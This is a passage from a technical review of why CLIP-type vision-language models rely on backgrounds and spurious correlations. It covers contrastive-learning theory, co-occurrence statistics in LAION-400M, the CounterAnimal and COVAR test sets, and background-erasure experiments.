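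If σ² = 1 and p is almost 1, the rule becomes 2z_core + z_spu > 0. For an animal of class 1 on the wrong background, the sum averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right 69% of the time. On the usual background, the average is 3 and the model is right 93% of the time. Accuracy on the balanced test is therefore 81%, close to the 84% possible with the core feature alone. For supervised training, Xue and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Sagawa and colleagues, which implies accuracy of at most two-thirds overall and one-third on mismatched backgrounds. The supervised model does better on pictures like those in training, with 99.4% accuracy.

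The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, needs many classes. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a supervised classifier cannot separate trees from the colour green. But photographs of wolves may have bare trees in the background, and a model can learn from captions that mention those trees that trees need not be green.

In the model of this mechanism, there are 2m classes. Each class has a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size α, and both also appear in pictures of other classes at β times their usual size, independently of each other. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised training reaches at most 60% on the test. Contrastive training reaches 100% if

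β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β²

For the same α and β, this requires almost 3,600 classes. The guarantee is impressive for a spurious feature ten times as large as the core feature, but it relies on a lot of sharing.

### Which details captions need

Both mechanisms depend on what the captions describe. In the first model, if captions give only the types of animal and background, the animal's weight falls from 1 + σ² to 1, and accuracy on mismatched backgrounds falls from 69% to 50%. Describing the individual cow restores the animal's advantage, but describing the shade of the grass makes no difference.

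In the second model, captions always name the main object and mention each of the other features with probability π. Accuracy is 100% when π is above a threshold and at most 50% when it is below. With 10,000 classes and the values of α and β given earlier, the threshold is about 36%. Captions that contain only the class label give no advantage.

Xue and colleagues tested the first prediction on handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training data, 99.5% of the images in each class had the same background colour, blue for one class and red for the other. In the test data, the colours were assigned at random. Contrastive training beat supervised training when the simulated captions specified the individual digit, but lost much of its accuracy when they did not. It hardly mattered how precisely the captions specified the shade of the background.

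They also trained models on two collections of captioned photographs, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested them on six altered versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models lost less accuracy than supervised models with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. This advantage shrank when they replaced the captions with class labels and, in a separate experiment, when they removed comparisons between pictures and captions of the same class. However, the two kinds of model had about the same accuracy on the altered pictures, because the contrastive models were less accurate on ordinary ones to begin with. Most of these models were small networks on top of pretrained encoders, so the experiments give only limited evidence about training a full CLIP model on web data.

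### The case that it does not help

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, reach the opposite conclusion from almost the same model. They keep the two classes, the linear encoders and the simplified loss, but they let the background feature have an average size μ instead of 1. Their theorem assumes that

μ ≥ (σ² + 2) / 2

which means μ ≥ 1.5 when σ² = 1. They interpret this as a background that takes up a relatively large part of the image. If the association in training is almost perfect, the model is then wrong on about half or more of the pictures with mismatched backgrounds. (The published proof has a slip in one covariance, writing 2μp − 1 where the data model gives μ(2p − 1), but the conclusion survives the correction.)

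The theorem contains no bound for supervised training. A high error rate for the contrastive model does not show that a supervised model would do as well, so the claim that CLIP's objective adds no robustness depends on the experiments. (In the same work, Wang and colleagues introduce CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds.)

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues placed objects from nine classes on plain coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the same background colour, and the other 20% had various colours. In the test, objects appeared on colours associated with other classes. The team further trained OpenAI's CLIP models with the contrastive loss, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and the background colour. For comparison, they trained the same image encoders with class labels.

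| Training | ResNet-50: usual colours | ResNet-50: changed colours | ViT-B/16: usual colours | ViT-B/16: changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions with object | 95.7% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions with object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Class labels | 94.4% | 5.3% | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Guessing among nine classes would score 11%. Most of the trained models did far worse, so they had evidently learned to choose the class that usually accompanied the colour. The original models lost less than two points when the colours changed, which shows that the further training created the dependence on colour. The 21.0% result does not fit the claim of no gain, since supervised training of the same encoder scored 1.3%. But it comes from one run, and the ResNet-50 results show the opposite.

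To rule out the possibility that CLIP's text encoder had failed to understand the captions, Wang and colleagues ran another test on coloured digits, replacing the captions with exact codes for digit and colour. The digit and the colour each agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. When they reversed the colours of two classes, contrastive and supervised training both scored 50.1%. In a version where the digit agreed with the label only 75% of the time, contrastive training scored 16.4% and supervised training 17.1%.

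The test setup makes the similar scores less surprising. With exact codes, the study treated contrastive training as two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit task is the same one the supervised model learns.

### Why the conclusions differ

The theorems disagree because they assume backgrounds of different strength. Putting a general μ into Xue and colleagues' calculation gives the rule

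(1 + πσ²) · z_core + μ(2p − 1) · z_spu > 0

where π is now the probability that a caption describes the individual animal. On a mismatched background, z_spu averages −μ, so the background's strength counts twice: once in the picture and once in the weight that training gives it. The model does better than chance on these pictures only if 1 + πσ² is greater than μ²(2p − 1).

The table applies this rule with σ² = 1, p almost 1 and very little variation in the background.

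| Background strength μ | Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, captions describe the individual animal | Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, captions give only the type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 77% |
| 1 (Xue and colleagues) | 69% | 50% |
| 1.5 (lowest value for Wang and colleagues) | 45% | 11% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% |

With detailed captions, accuracy falls below chance when μ exceeds about 1.4, a value between those the two papers assume. Xue and colleagues' bound never falls below chance because they fix μ at 1. Neither theorem is evidence about which value of μ suits web photographs. Feature size also matters more in linear models than in deep networks, which can amplify a small feature or suppress a large one.

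The experiments also differ in their captions. "A photo of a bird" is the same for every bird, so Wang and colleagues' captions leave out the individual variation that Xue and colleagues' first mechanism requires. Both theories predict trouble in that case, and the scores near zero on changed colours resemble those in the lower right of the table. The experiments show convincingly that a contrastive loss alone does not protect a model from spurious correlations, but they do not test whether detailed descriptions of the objects would.

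Wang and colleagues' theorem, which has only two classes and no secondary objects, also lacks inter-class sharing. Web captions cover far more classes and often mention several things in a picture, so they could provide some of the sharing that Xue and colleagues describe, but captions that name only the main object provide none.

Longer captions do not necessarily help. Adding the background colour to the captions lowered the ViT-B/16 model's accuracy on changed colours from 21.0% to 1.7%. Xie and colleagues also cite an experiment in which replacing the original captions with longer ones reduced retrieval accuracy from 84.2% to 74.1%. If Xue and colleagues are right, a caption helps when it describes how one duck differs from other ducks, or when it mentions a duck in an image whose main subject is something else.

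## Do associations in web data predict the errors?

Agarwal and colleagues sorted CLIP's answers by background and found that when the background was railway tracks, CLIP often answered "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever the object was. They think trains and tracks likely appear together often in CLIP's training data. To test this, researchers need to count how often objects and backgrounds appear together in the training data and check whether those counts predict the errors. OpenAI did not release that data, so researchers have mostly used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs that other groups have used to train CLIP models.

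### How web data become entangled

Some associations come from where things are usually found. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* that most polar bears have snow behind them, though a polar bear on grass is possible. Other associations come from what people choose to post. Online shops show mugs on plain white backgrounds far more often than in a sink.

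OpenAI's method of collecting data probably did little to change this. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Such a cap limits the number of duck pictures but not the proportion that show water. If 95% of the matching pictures show water, about 19,000 of the 20,000 kept will too.

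Captions add to the problem when they leave out the usual surroundings. If the caption for a photo of a duck on a pond mentions only the duck, training can link the pond only to the word "duck".

Filtering may strengthen the associations. Raw web data contain spam, duplicates and captions unrelated to the picture, so LAION-400M includes only pairs to which an existing CLIP model gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. If that model relied on ponds to recognise ducks, a correctly captioned photo of a duck in a car park could score a few hundredths lower than one of a duck on a pond and fall below the threshold. The size of this effect would depend on how many such pairs score close to 0.3.

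*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) reports that background patches in Waterbirds can match the class prompt better than bird patches. The proposed reason, given earlier for cows on grass, is that the background varies less than the animal. This is plausible, but it rests on similarities the model computes, not on counts from its training data.

### Pointwise mutual information

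Common things often appear together by chance, so a raw count of pairs is a poor measure of association. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the frequency of a pair with the frequency that chance would produce:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of pictures that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. PMI is zero if a and b are independent, positive if they appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they appear together less often.

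In an invented collection of 1,000,000 pictures, 2,000 show a duck, 20 show a grebe (a less common waterbird), 50,000 show a pond and 10,000 show a car park. By chance alone, a duck and a pond would appear together in 2,000 × 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 100 pictures.

| Pair | Pictures with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck and pond | 1,000 | 100 | log 10 = 2.3 |
| Duck and car park | 2 | 20 | log 0.1 = −2.3 |
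| Grebe and pond | 10 | 1 | log 10 = 2.3 |

PMI separates how often a pair occurs from how often each of its members occurs. For example, grebes are as strongly associated with ponds as ducks are, even though grebes on ponds are a hundred times rarer than ducks on ponds.

For a classifier, the difference between two classes' PMI with a background matters more than either value alone. The PMI of waterbird and water minus the PMI of landbird and water equals log [ p(water | waterbird) / p(water | landbird) ], which is log 19, or about 2.9, in the earlier worked example. A low PMI between the correct class and the background therefore does the most harm when another class has a high PMI with that background.

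### Word pairs in LAION-400M

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated PMI from the captions of LAION-400M. They removed words such as "the", reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and kept the 21,718 that occurred more than 10,000 times. They counted each word and each pair of words, and added a small constant to the counts so that pairs which never shared a caption also had a PMI.

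Their formula shifts every value down by the same amount, which makes even associated pairs negative but does not affect the differences between values. "Speaker" has a PMI of −19.1 with "cable" and −23.8 with "butter". If the logarithms are natural, "speaker" appears with "cable" about 110 times as often as with "butter", relative to chance.

For the main test, Qu and Xie selected 200,000 word pairs in which only one word named an ImageNet category. A language model wrote a sentence for each pair, and an image generator drew the scene. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified the images into ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. When they averaged PMI over all the word pairs in each sentence, the gap was 18 points.

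A second test used real ImageNet photographs, each with a picture of the other object pasted at a random position and at no more than 10% of the photograph's size. The gap was 10 points.

They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model that uses a CLIP image encoder. They trained a version whose encoder had been trained on LAION-400M, so that it matched the data they had counted. For this model, they averaged PMI over all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer.

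| Test | Correlation of PMI with accuracy | Gap between top and bottom 5% of PMI |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, generated images | 0.97 | 14 points |
| CLIP, photographs with a pasted object | 0.75 | 10 points |
| LLaVA, questions about text in pictures | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, open questions about pictures | 0.62 | 15 points |
| LLaVA, yes/no questions about pictures | 0.80 | 4 points |

The correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over groups of images with similar PMI, because CLIP's answer to a single image is either right or wrong. Across single images, a gap of 14 points would give a correlation of roughly 0.1 or less. PMI therefore predicts the average accuracy of a large group very well, but predicts poorly whether CLIP will get a particular image right.

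The results for LLaVA are harder to attribute to the image encoder. Its language model learned from text in which the same words also appear together, and the questions with low PMI may be more difficult. Qu and Xie found similar gaps (10 points for text in pictures and 13 for open questions) in the standard LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder OpenAI trained on other data. They infer that web collections share many associations, which may be right, but questions that are difficult for any model would produce the same gaps.

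Qu and Xie also found that, when "yes" was the correct answer, LLaVA gave it more often if the words in the question had a high PMI. This fits their view that the model answers "yes" regardless of the picture, but questions for which "yes" is wrong would test that view better.

### Combinations that never occurred together

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about CLIP in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They looked for test images and captions whose objects each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. They counted an object as present in a training pair only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger found it in the image.

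The task was retrieval, in which CLIP has to find the picture that belongs to a caption, or the caption that belongs to a picture. A result was correct if the right item was among the first ten. For each test item, Wiedemer and colleagues took the geometric mean of how often its objects appeared in the training data. A rare object lowers this mean a lot. If one object appeared 1,000,000 times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary mean is about 500,000.

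This mean predicted success on new combinations for models trained on 3 million to 400 million pairs, and for a model trained on 30 million synthetic images. CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for pictures, and slightly worse on new ones when searching for captions. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to represent objects independently of one another.

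The two studies may seem to disagree because they use different kinds of prompt. A caption in a retrieval test usually names several objects, so an unusual combination helps to identify the right picture. In Qu and Xie's test, the prompt names only the class, so whatever appears with it can only distract the model. This fits the causal model, in which naming both object and background in the prompt removes the effect of how often they appear together. A model may represent a duck and a car park well enough to match a picture to "a duck in a car park", but still score that picture lower for "a duck".

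Some of the new combinations may also have appeared in the training pictures. If thousands of pictures show a dog, a tree and a bench, but no caption names all three, the combination counts as unseen. This probably explains much of why 89–98% of the items were new combinations when CLIP started its search from an image, compared with 17–44% when it started from a caption. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. They expect their results to extend to objects and backgrounds, but they did not test this.

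### Other explanations for the correlation

Qu and Xie's PMI measures associations between words, and captions are a distorted record of what pictures show. In the invented example from the earlier discussion of captions, 95% of duck photographs show water, and writers mention the surroundings in 10% of these but in 60% of the others. Of 1,000 such photographs, 950 show water and 50 do not, a ratio of 19 to 1. But only 95 captions mention the water and 30 mention other surroundings, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Word counts would therefore understate the associations that writers consider too obvious to mention.

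Words are also ambiguous. Qu and Xie identified each ImageNet class by the last word of its name, so "music speaker" became "speaker", which in many captions will mean a person at a lectern. Such errors probably weaken the correlation. Any remaining effect of word frequency probably weakens it too, since the highest PMI values require two rare words and the lowest belong to common words that never appear together. If rare objects are harder to recognise, accuracy should fall at the high end of PMI, but Qu and Xie found that it rose.

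A more serious problem is that unusual pairs can be difficult for other reasons. An image generator may draw butter on a speaker badly because its training data contained few such scenes. CLIP labelled that picture "joystick", a class with no obvious connection to butter. If a spurious correlation with butter had caused the error, one would expect a class that often appears with butter. Qu and Xie relate PMI to accuracy but not to the particular wrong answers, so their results do not distinguish errors caused by associations from errors caused by objects being harder to recognise.

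Pasting objects onto real photographs removes some of this doubt, because the original object looks the same before and after. The experiment shows that the added object changes CLIP's answers. But Qu and Xie could not assign PMI at random, and objects that rarely appear together also tend to differ in meaning and appearance.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) test how well the difference between an object and the one it replaces predicts errors, without using counts from training data. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes and inserted others. They measured the distance between the old and new objects using the weights that ten image classifiers had learned for the two classes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant objects than for the closest. The decline appeared in all 35 models, including CLIP, and persisted after controls for the object,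 its size and position, and the background.

Two classes can have similar weights because they look alike, share surroundings, or both. The experiment therefore confirms that a mismatched scene lowers accuracy, but the reason could be appearance, surroundings, or both. Measuring distance with CLIP's text embeddings or WordNet, a database of word meanings, gave different curves. In some scenes, mostly of human surroundings, accuracy even rose with distance.

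### Counting what the pictures show

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the count needed for the causal claim. It compares words in captions with the perceived gender of people in the images. A person's gender is a nuisance factor for a word such as "sailor", so the comparison pairs a class in the text with a nuisance factor in the image.

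They ran a person detector on the 376 million pairs that were still available and had a classifier label about 200 million people. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer each word's CLIP embedding was to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in this difference across words, depending on which pictures they used to test the model.

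These percentages describe variation between words, so they do not mean that balanced data would remove 57% to 71% of the bias. The classifier was also built on a CLIP-type model, and it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. The measure of the data may therefore contain some of the associations it is supposed to explain. The result is still good evidence that associations between captions and visible nuisance factors carry over into CLIP.

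None of these studies counts how often objects appear with particular backgrounds in the pre-training images. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) counts misleading attributes in images, and more than half the images contained at least one in most of the 11 datasets. But those datasets are used to evaluate models, so the counts cannot show what was in a model's pre-training data.

### Experiments that change the data

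Wang and colleagues went beyond correlation by adding coloured backgrounds to training images, which created an association that the models then learned. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) sets up a similar test with natural photographs. Each of two similar animals appears on only one background in training, and the test reverses the pairings.

Qu and Xie tried to weaken an association by training CLIP further on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects. On new photographs of this kind, the gap between high and low PMI fell from 10 points to 1. On the generated images, the gap was nearly the same as after further training on ordinary photographs. CLIP may have learned to ignore small pasted pictures without getting better at recognising objects in unusual combinations.

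All these experiments change what a model learns after pre-training. They make it likely that associations in web data cause some of CLIP's errors, since the same kind of model readily learns such associations from smaller datasets. Measuring how many errors these associations cause would require training CLIP models from scratch on web collections that differ only in how often certain objects and backgrounds appear together.

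## How much do CLIP-type models rely on background?

A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised 97.6% of polar bears photographed on snow but only 70.9% of those photographed on grass. The photographs are from CounterAnimal, a test set Wang and colleagues built to find backgrounds that mislead CLIP. Across the set's 45 kinds of animal, the same model's average accuracy was 67.1% on the easiest backgrounds and 37.0% on the hardest.

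The two sets of photographs differ in more than their backgrounds, and this model's mistakes determined which backgrounds went into each set. On their project page, Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat such drops as a measure of how far a model relies on background. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's image representations, reuses the photographs and uses the drops in the same way.

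### How CounterAnimal was built

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, and those where the animal was largely hidden or filled too little of the frame. They labelled each background by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, sky and "human" (a beetle on someone's hand, for instance).

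The CLIP model then classified the photographs among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the prompt "A photo of {label}." Wang and colleagues kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. They put the animal's photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. This left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

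The gap is much wider for some animals than for polar bears. The model recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. For water snakes, accuracy fell from 68.9% on water to 1.2% on the ground.

### The effect of choosing by accuracy

Picking the best and worst backgrounds by accuracy exaggerates the difference between them, because some of the variation is luck. If a model's true accuracy at recognising an animal were 50% on each of two backgrounds, the accuracies measured on 100 photographs per background would still differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time. The rule would keep many such animals and record a gap for each.

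Luck can't explain most of the 30-point drop, since 35 of the 45 animals lost more than 20 points. But the selection did inflate it. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with the average of 80 prompts written by OpenAI, the same model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They conclude that their procedure mainly overfitted the prompt. It also overfitted the model to some extent. Beavers on grass were in the hard group, but another CLIP model trained on the same data recognised them more often than beavers in water (85.0% against 75.7%).

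All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison lost accuracy on the hard group, by 9 to 30 points depending on the model and its training data. The drop is therefore not limited to the model used to choose the groups. However, this does not establish that the background caused it, because every model would also do worse if the hard photographs happened to show animals from further away.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the hard backgrounds are unusual in web data. For each animal, they counted the backgrounds in the 100 images that best matched its name in LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Among the polar bears, 17 images showed snow and one showed grass. For arctic foxes, snow was the easy background, but grass was slightly more common (26 images to 23). The counts are small, and the images that best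 match a name are not a random sample. If the search tool ranked them with a CLIP-type model, it would have favoured typical surroundings.

### Do ImageNet models rely on background less?

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same design. A ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet lost 15.5 points, while OpenAI's CLIP model with ViT-B/32 as its image encoder lost 23.5. The groups were chosen using a CLIP model with this encoder. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds.

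The comparison favours ImageNet models, because the groups were built from a CLIP model's failures. Wang and colleagues address this in an appendix by repeating the procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which produces a second test set called CounterAnimal-I. The table gives accuracy on the easy and hard groups of each test set, with the drop in brackets.

| Model | Groups chosen with CLIP | Groups chosen with an ImageNet model |
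|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the first groups) | 67.1% → 37.0% (30.2) | 57.3% → 37.6% (19.7) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1% → 45.6% (23.5) | 67.0% → 47.1% (19.8) |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 79.8% → 64.4% (15.5) | 78.3% → 55.4% (22.9) |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (chose the second groups) | 81.4% → 66.1% (15.4) | 80.7% → 53.0% (27.7) |

The ranking reverses, and in each column the model used to choose the groups has the largest drop. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that their procedure works for any kind of model and that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious correlations. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the reversal also means that neither test set can show which kind of model relies more on background.

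The two kinds of model may also share more associations than Wang and colleagues suggest. Of the nine animals whose chosen backgrounds they list, eight have the same easy background in both test sets. The sets differ mostly in the hard background. For ostriches, for example, it is water in one and rock in the other.

Comparing the two groups is also difficult because the ImageNet models started from a higher accuracy, and more accurate models generally lose less. Among models that scored between 79.5% and 81.5% on CounterAnimal's easy group, the CLIP models lost 13.5 to 19.1 points and the ImageNet models lost 13.7 to 15.5. The gap is wider at around 85%, where the CLIP models lost 12.6 to 15.1 points and the one ImageNet model lost 10.0. ImageNet models therefore have a small advantage over CLIP models of similar accuracy, though CounterAnimal was built from CLIP's mistakes.

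The CLIP models' 20-point losses on CounterAnimal-I are more informative than the headline drop. The groups in that set were not chosen using a CLIP model's errors, so the choice could not have inflated the losses in the same way. The comparison is still between natural photographs, which can differ in more than background.

### What else changes with the background

An animal can look different in different places. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, and CounterAnimal compares both on snow and on grass. The model recognised 67.5% of arctic foxes on snow and 26.1% on grass, but the change in coat may explain this gap as much as the change in background. The same problem affects tests that reuse these photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* gives ptarmigans and prairie chickens as an example pair for its reversed-background test.

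A vulture's posture also changes with the background, since it spreads its wings to fly in the sky but is usually perched in a tree. Agarwal and colleagues make this objection about the flamingos in CounterAnimal, which stand in the easy photographs and often have other poses in the hard ones. They argue that the dataset mixes the effect of background with those of pose, viewpoint and size, and that many of the errors come from confusing similar species.

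Some of Wang and colleagues' own results fit this view. The drop for the model used to choose the groups falls from 30.2 to 16.1 points if an answer counts as right whenever the correct animal is among the model's first five choices. So in many of the hard photographs, the model ranked the correct animal just below a rival. Removing all but the 20 labels that the model confused most left the drop at about 31 points. But these results don't show whether the rival labels described similar animals or animals from similar places.

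### The cluster-importance measure

To find out which part of a picture an answer depends on, Agarwal and colleagues developed a measure called Concept Cluster Importance. It works on a CLIP model that is already trained, in four steps:

1. The image encoder divides the picture into patches (14 × 14 of them in ViT-B/16) and produces a vector for each. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the patches into groups with similar vectors, such as the bird, the water and the far bank.
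2. The measure blocks one cluster at a time. In every layer of the encoder, it sets the attention to that cluster's patches to zero, so no information from them can reach the final embedding.
3. It recalculates the cosine similarity between the picture and the label. If s is the original similarity and sₖ the similarity with cluster k blocked, the drop is Δₖ = s − sₖ.
4. It divides each drop by the total, wₖ = Δₖ / Σⱼ Δⱼ, and colours each cluster by its weight to make a heatmap.

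Suppose a picture's similarity to "water ouzel" is 0.30, and that it falls to 0.24 without the water and to 0.28 without the bird. If the rest of the picture has no effect, the water gets a weight of 75% and the bird 25%.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the heatmaps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time, and measuring accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. On ImageNet, the area was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions matter to CLIP.

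They then used the heatmaps to sort CLIP's errors. A segmentation program outlined the object, and an error counted as background-driven if the heatmap for the wrong label overlapped more with the background than with the object. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to assess, from the two class names, whether a person might confuse the classes. If so, the error counted as fine-grained confusion.

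OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. By this measure, the background was responsible for 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point increase in errors. Fine-grained confusion made up 60.4% of the errors across both groups.

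That figure is probably too low, because the heatmap explains the similarity to one label, while CLIP's answer depends on the difference between labels. In an invented example, a picture of a ptarmigan on grass has a similarity of 0.30 to "prairie chicken" and 0.29 to "ptarmigan". Blocking the bird lowers the "prairie chicken" score to 0.20, and blocking the grass lowers it to 0.28. The heatmap therefore gives the bird 83% of the weight, and the error counts as fine-grained confusion. But if blocking the grass left the "ptarmigan" score at 0.29, the model would have answered correctly without the grass, which means the grass caused the error.

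Confusion between similar species and dependence on background can therefore both contribute to the same error. As in the worked example of the bird on water, the background has the most influence when the animal's appearance is ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues show convincingly that a drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal doesn't directly measure background dependence, but their percentages don't establish how large that dependence is.

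### COVAR, a set of edited images

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a dataset in which they controlled what changed between pictures. They started with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. An image editor placed each object in 20 new settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, with instructions to leave the object intact, which produced 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 altered versions of each picture, for example by turning it upside down or showing the object from another angle, bringing the total to 396,000.

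The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model fell by an average of 23.8 points on images with new backgrounds. It fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, so the average can be a poor guide to the drop for a particular object.

The background accounted for 15.6% of this model's errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. The next table gives the range of results for 18 CLIP-type models, including several versions of SigLIP.

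| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Share of errors due to background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 47.9–65.2% | 14.0–36.0% |
| New background, upside down | 26.8–55.0% | 13.2–36.1% |
| New background, new viewpoint | 21.8–36.7% | 14.4–34.7% |
| New background, smaller object | 22.1–39.3% | 28.4–50.7% |

Shrinking the object raised the background's share in all 18 models, by 10 to 27 points. Turning the picture upside down changed that share by less than 2.5 points in every model, although accuracy always fell. The contrast reported earlier for one OpenAI model is therefore a general pattern. However, part of the increase for small objects may be mechanical, because a heatmap will overlap more with the background when the object covers little of the picture, even if the method places the highlights poorly.

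The editing may also have changed the objects themselves. If the editor altered a slug's texture while moving it to a living room, the slug would be harder to recognize regardless of the new background. The software that generated new viewpoints had to invent parts of the object that the photograph did not show, which could explain some of the low accuracy in that row.

The labels CLIP gave most often for each background include "Arabian camel" for deserts and "bullfrog" for swamps. These are weak evidence that CLIP relies on background, because camels and bullfrogs are among the 33 classes and some of the answers were correct. The "bullet train" answers for railway tracks are stronger evidence, because COVAR contains no bullet trains.

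### Erasing the background

A simpler edit is to remove the background. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) did this with Waterbirds, using the dataset's outlines of the birds. They compared CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the original pictures with its accuracy on the birds alone, using the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird".

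Removing the backgrounds from bird images made three versions of CLIP more accurate on landbirds shown on water and waterbirds shown on land. It made them less accurate on waterbirds shown on water and changed their accuracy on landbirds shown on land relatively little. Removing the water therefore made the models less likely to answer "waterbird" for both kinds of bird, as one would expect if CLIP had treated water as evidence for that label.

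On the original pictures, one of the models scored 90.4% on average but only 35.7% on its worst group. Ranasinghe and colleagues used long lists of species names as prompts and measured 48.1% for waterbirds on land with their baseline CLIP model. The models differ, but the terms "landbird" and "waterbird" are probably also less informative to CLIP than species names, which would give the background more influence on the result.

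Dai and Joshi also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, which removes the text encoder from the comparison. Erasing the backgrounds barely changed its average accuracy, from 97.8% to 97.7%, but raised its worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 91.1%. The gap between the two shrank from 25.6 to 6.6 points, so about three-quarters of it came from the background. A second CLIP model, with a ResNet encoder, gave almost the same proportion. This is the cleanest estimate among these studies, since the birds did not change. However, it applies to a classifier trained on data in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the birds, not to zero-shot CLIP.

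### Background associations in the prompts

A prompt that names only an animal can also match its usual surroundings. Dai and Joshi compared "a photo of a camel" and "a photo of a cow" with 800 to 1,000 pictures each of deserts and pastures, none of which showed the animal in question. The camel prompt was closer to the deserts and the cow prompt to the pastures. They found similar patterns for polar bears with glaciers and for pandas with bamboo forests. For "a photo of a dog", they found no comparable difference between forest and desert.

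The crossed result for camels and cows rules out the possibility that deserts simply score higher with every prompt. Dai and Joshi conclude that the associations contaminate CLIP's text embeddings, but similarity depends on both the text and image embeddings. The text encoder may place "camel" near words for deserts, or the image encoder may give an empty desert some of the features of a camel picture. The experiment shows that an empty desert matches "camel" better than "cow", but it doesn't locate the association in either encoder.

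### Looking for unexpected cues inside CLIP

These tests all start with a background that someone already suspects. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for unexpected cues of any kind. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of CLIP's internal image vectors as a sum of a few components from a large set:

x ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ + b

Here vᵢ is the direction of component i, aᵢ is how strongly the picture activates it, and b is a constant. The set had 30,000 components, and at most 64 could be active for any one picture. To interpret a component, one looks at the pictures that activate it most, which might all show red berries or printed letters.

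The contribution of component j to the match between a picture and a prompt is approximately

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

where y is their cosine similarity. This estimates how much the similarity would fall if the component were absent. For each ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues calculated the usual contribution of every component in about 200 pictures of the class. They then looked at pictures of other things that nevertheless matched the class name well, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual value.

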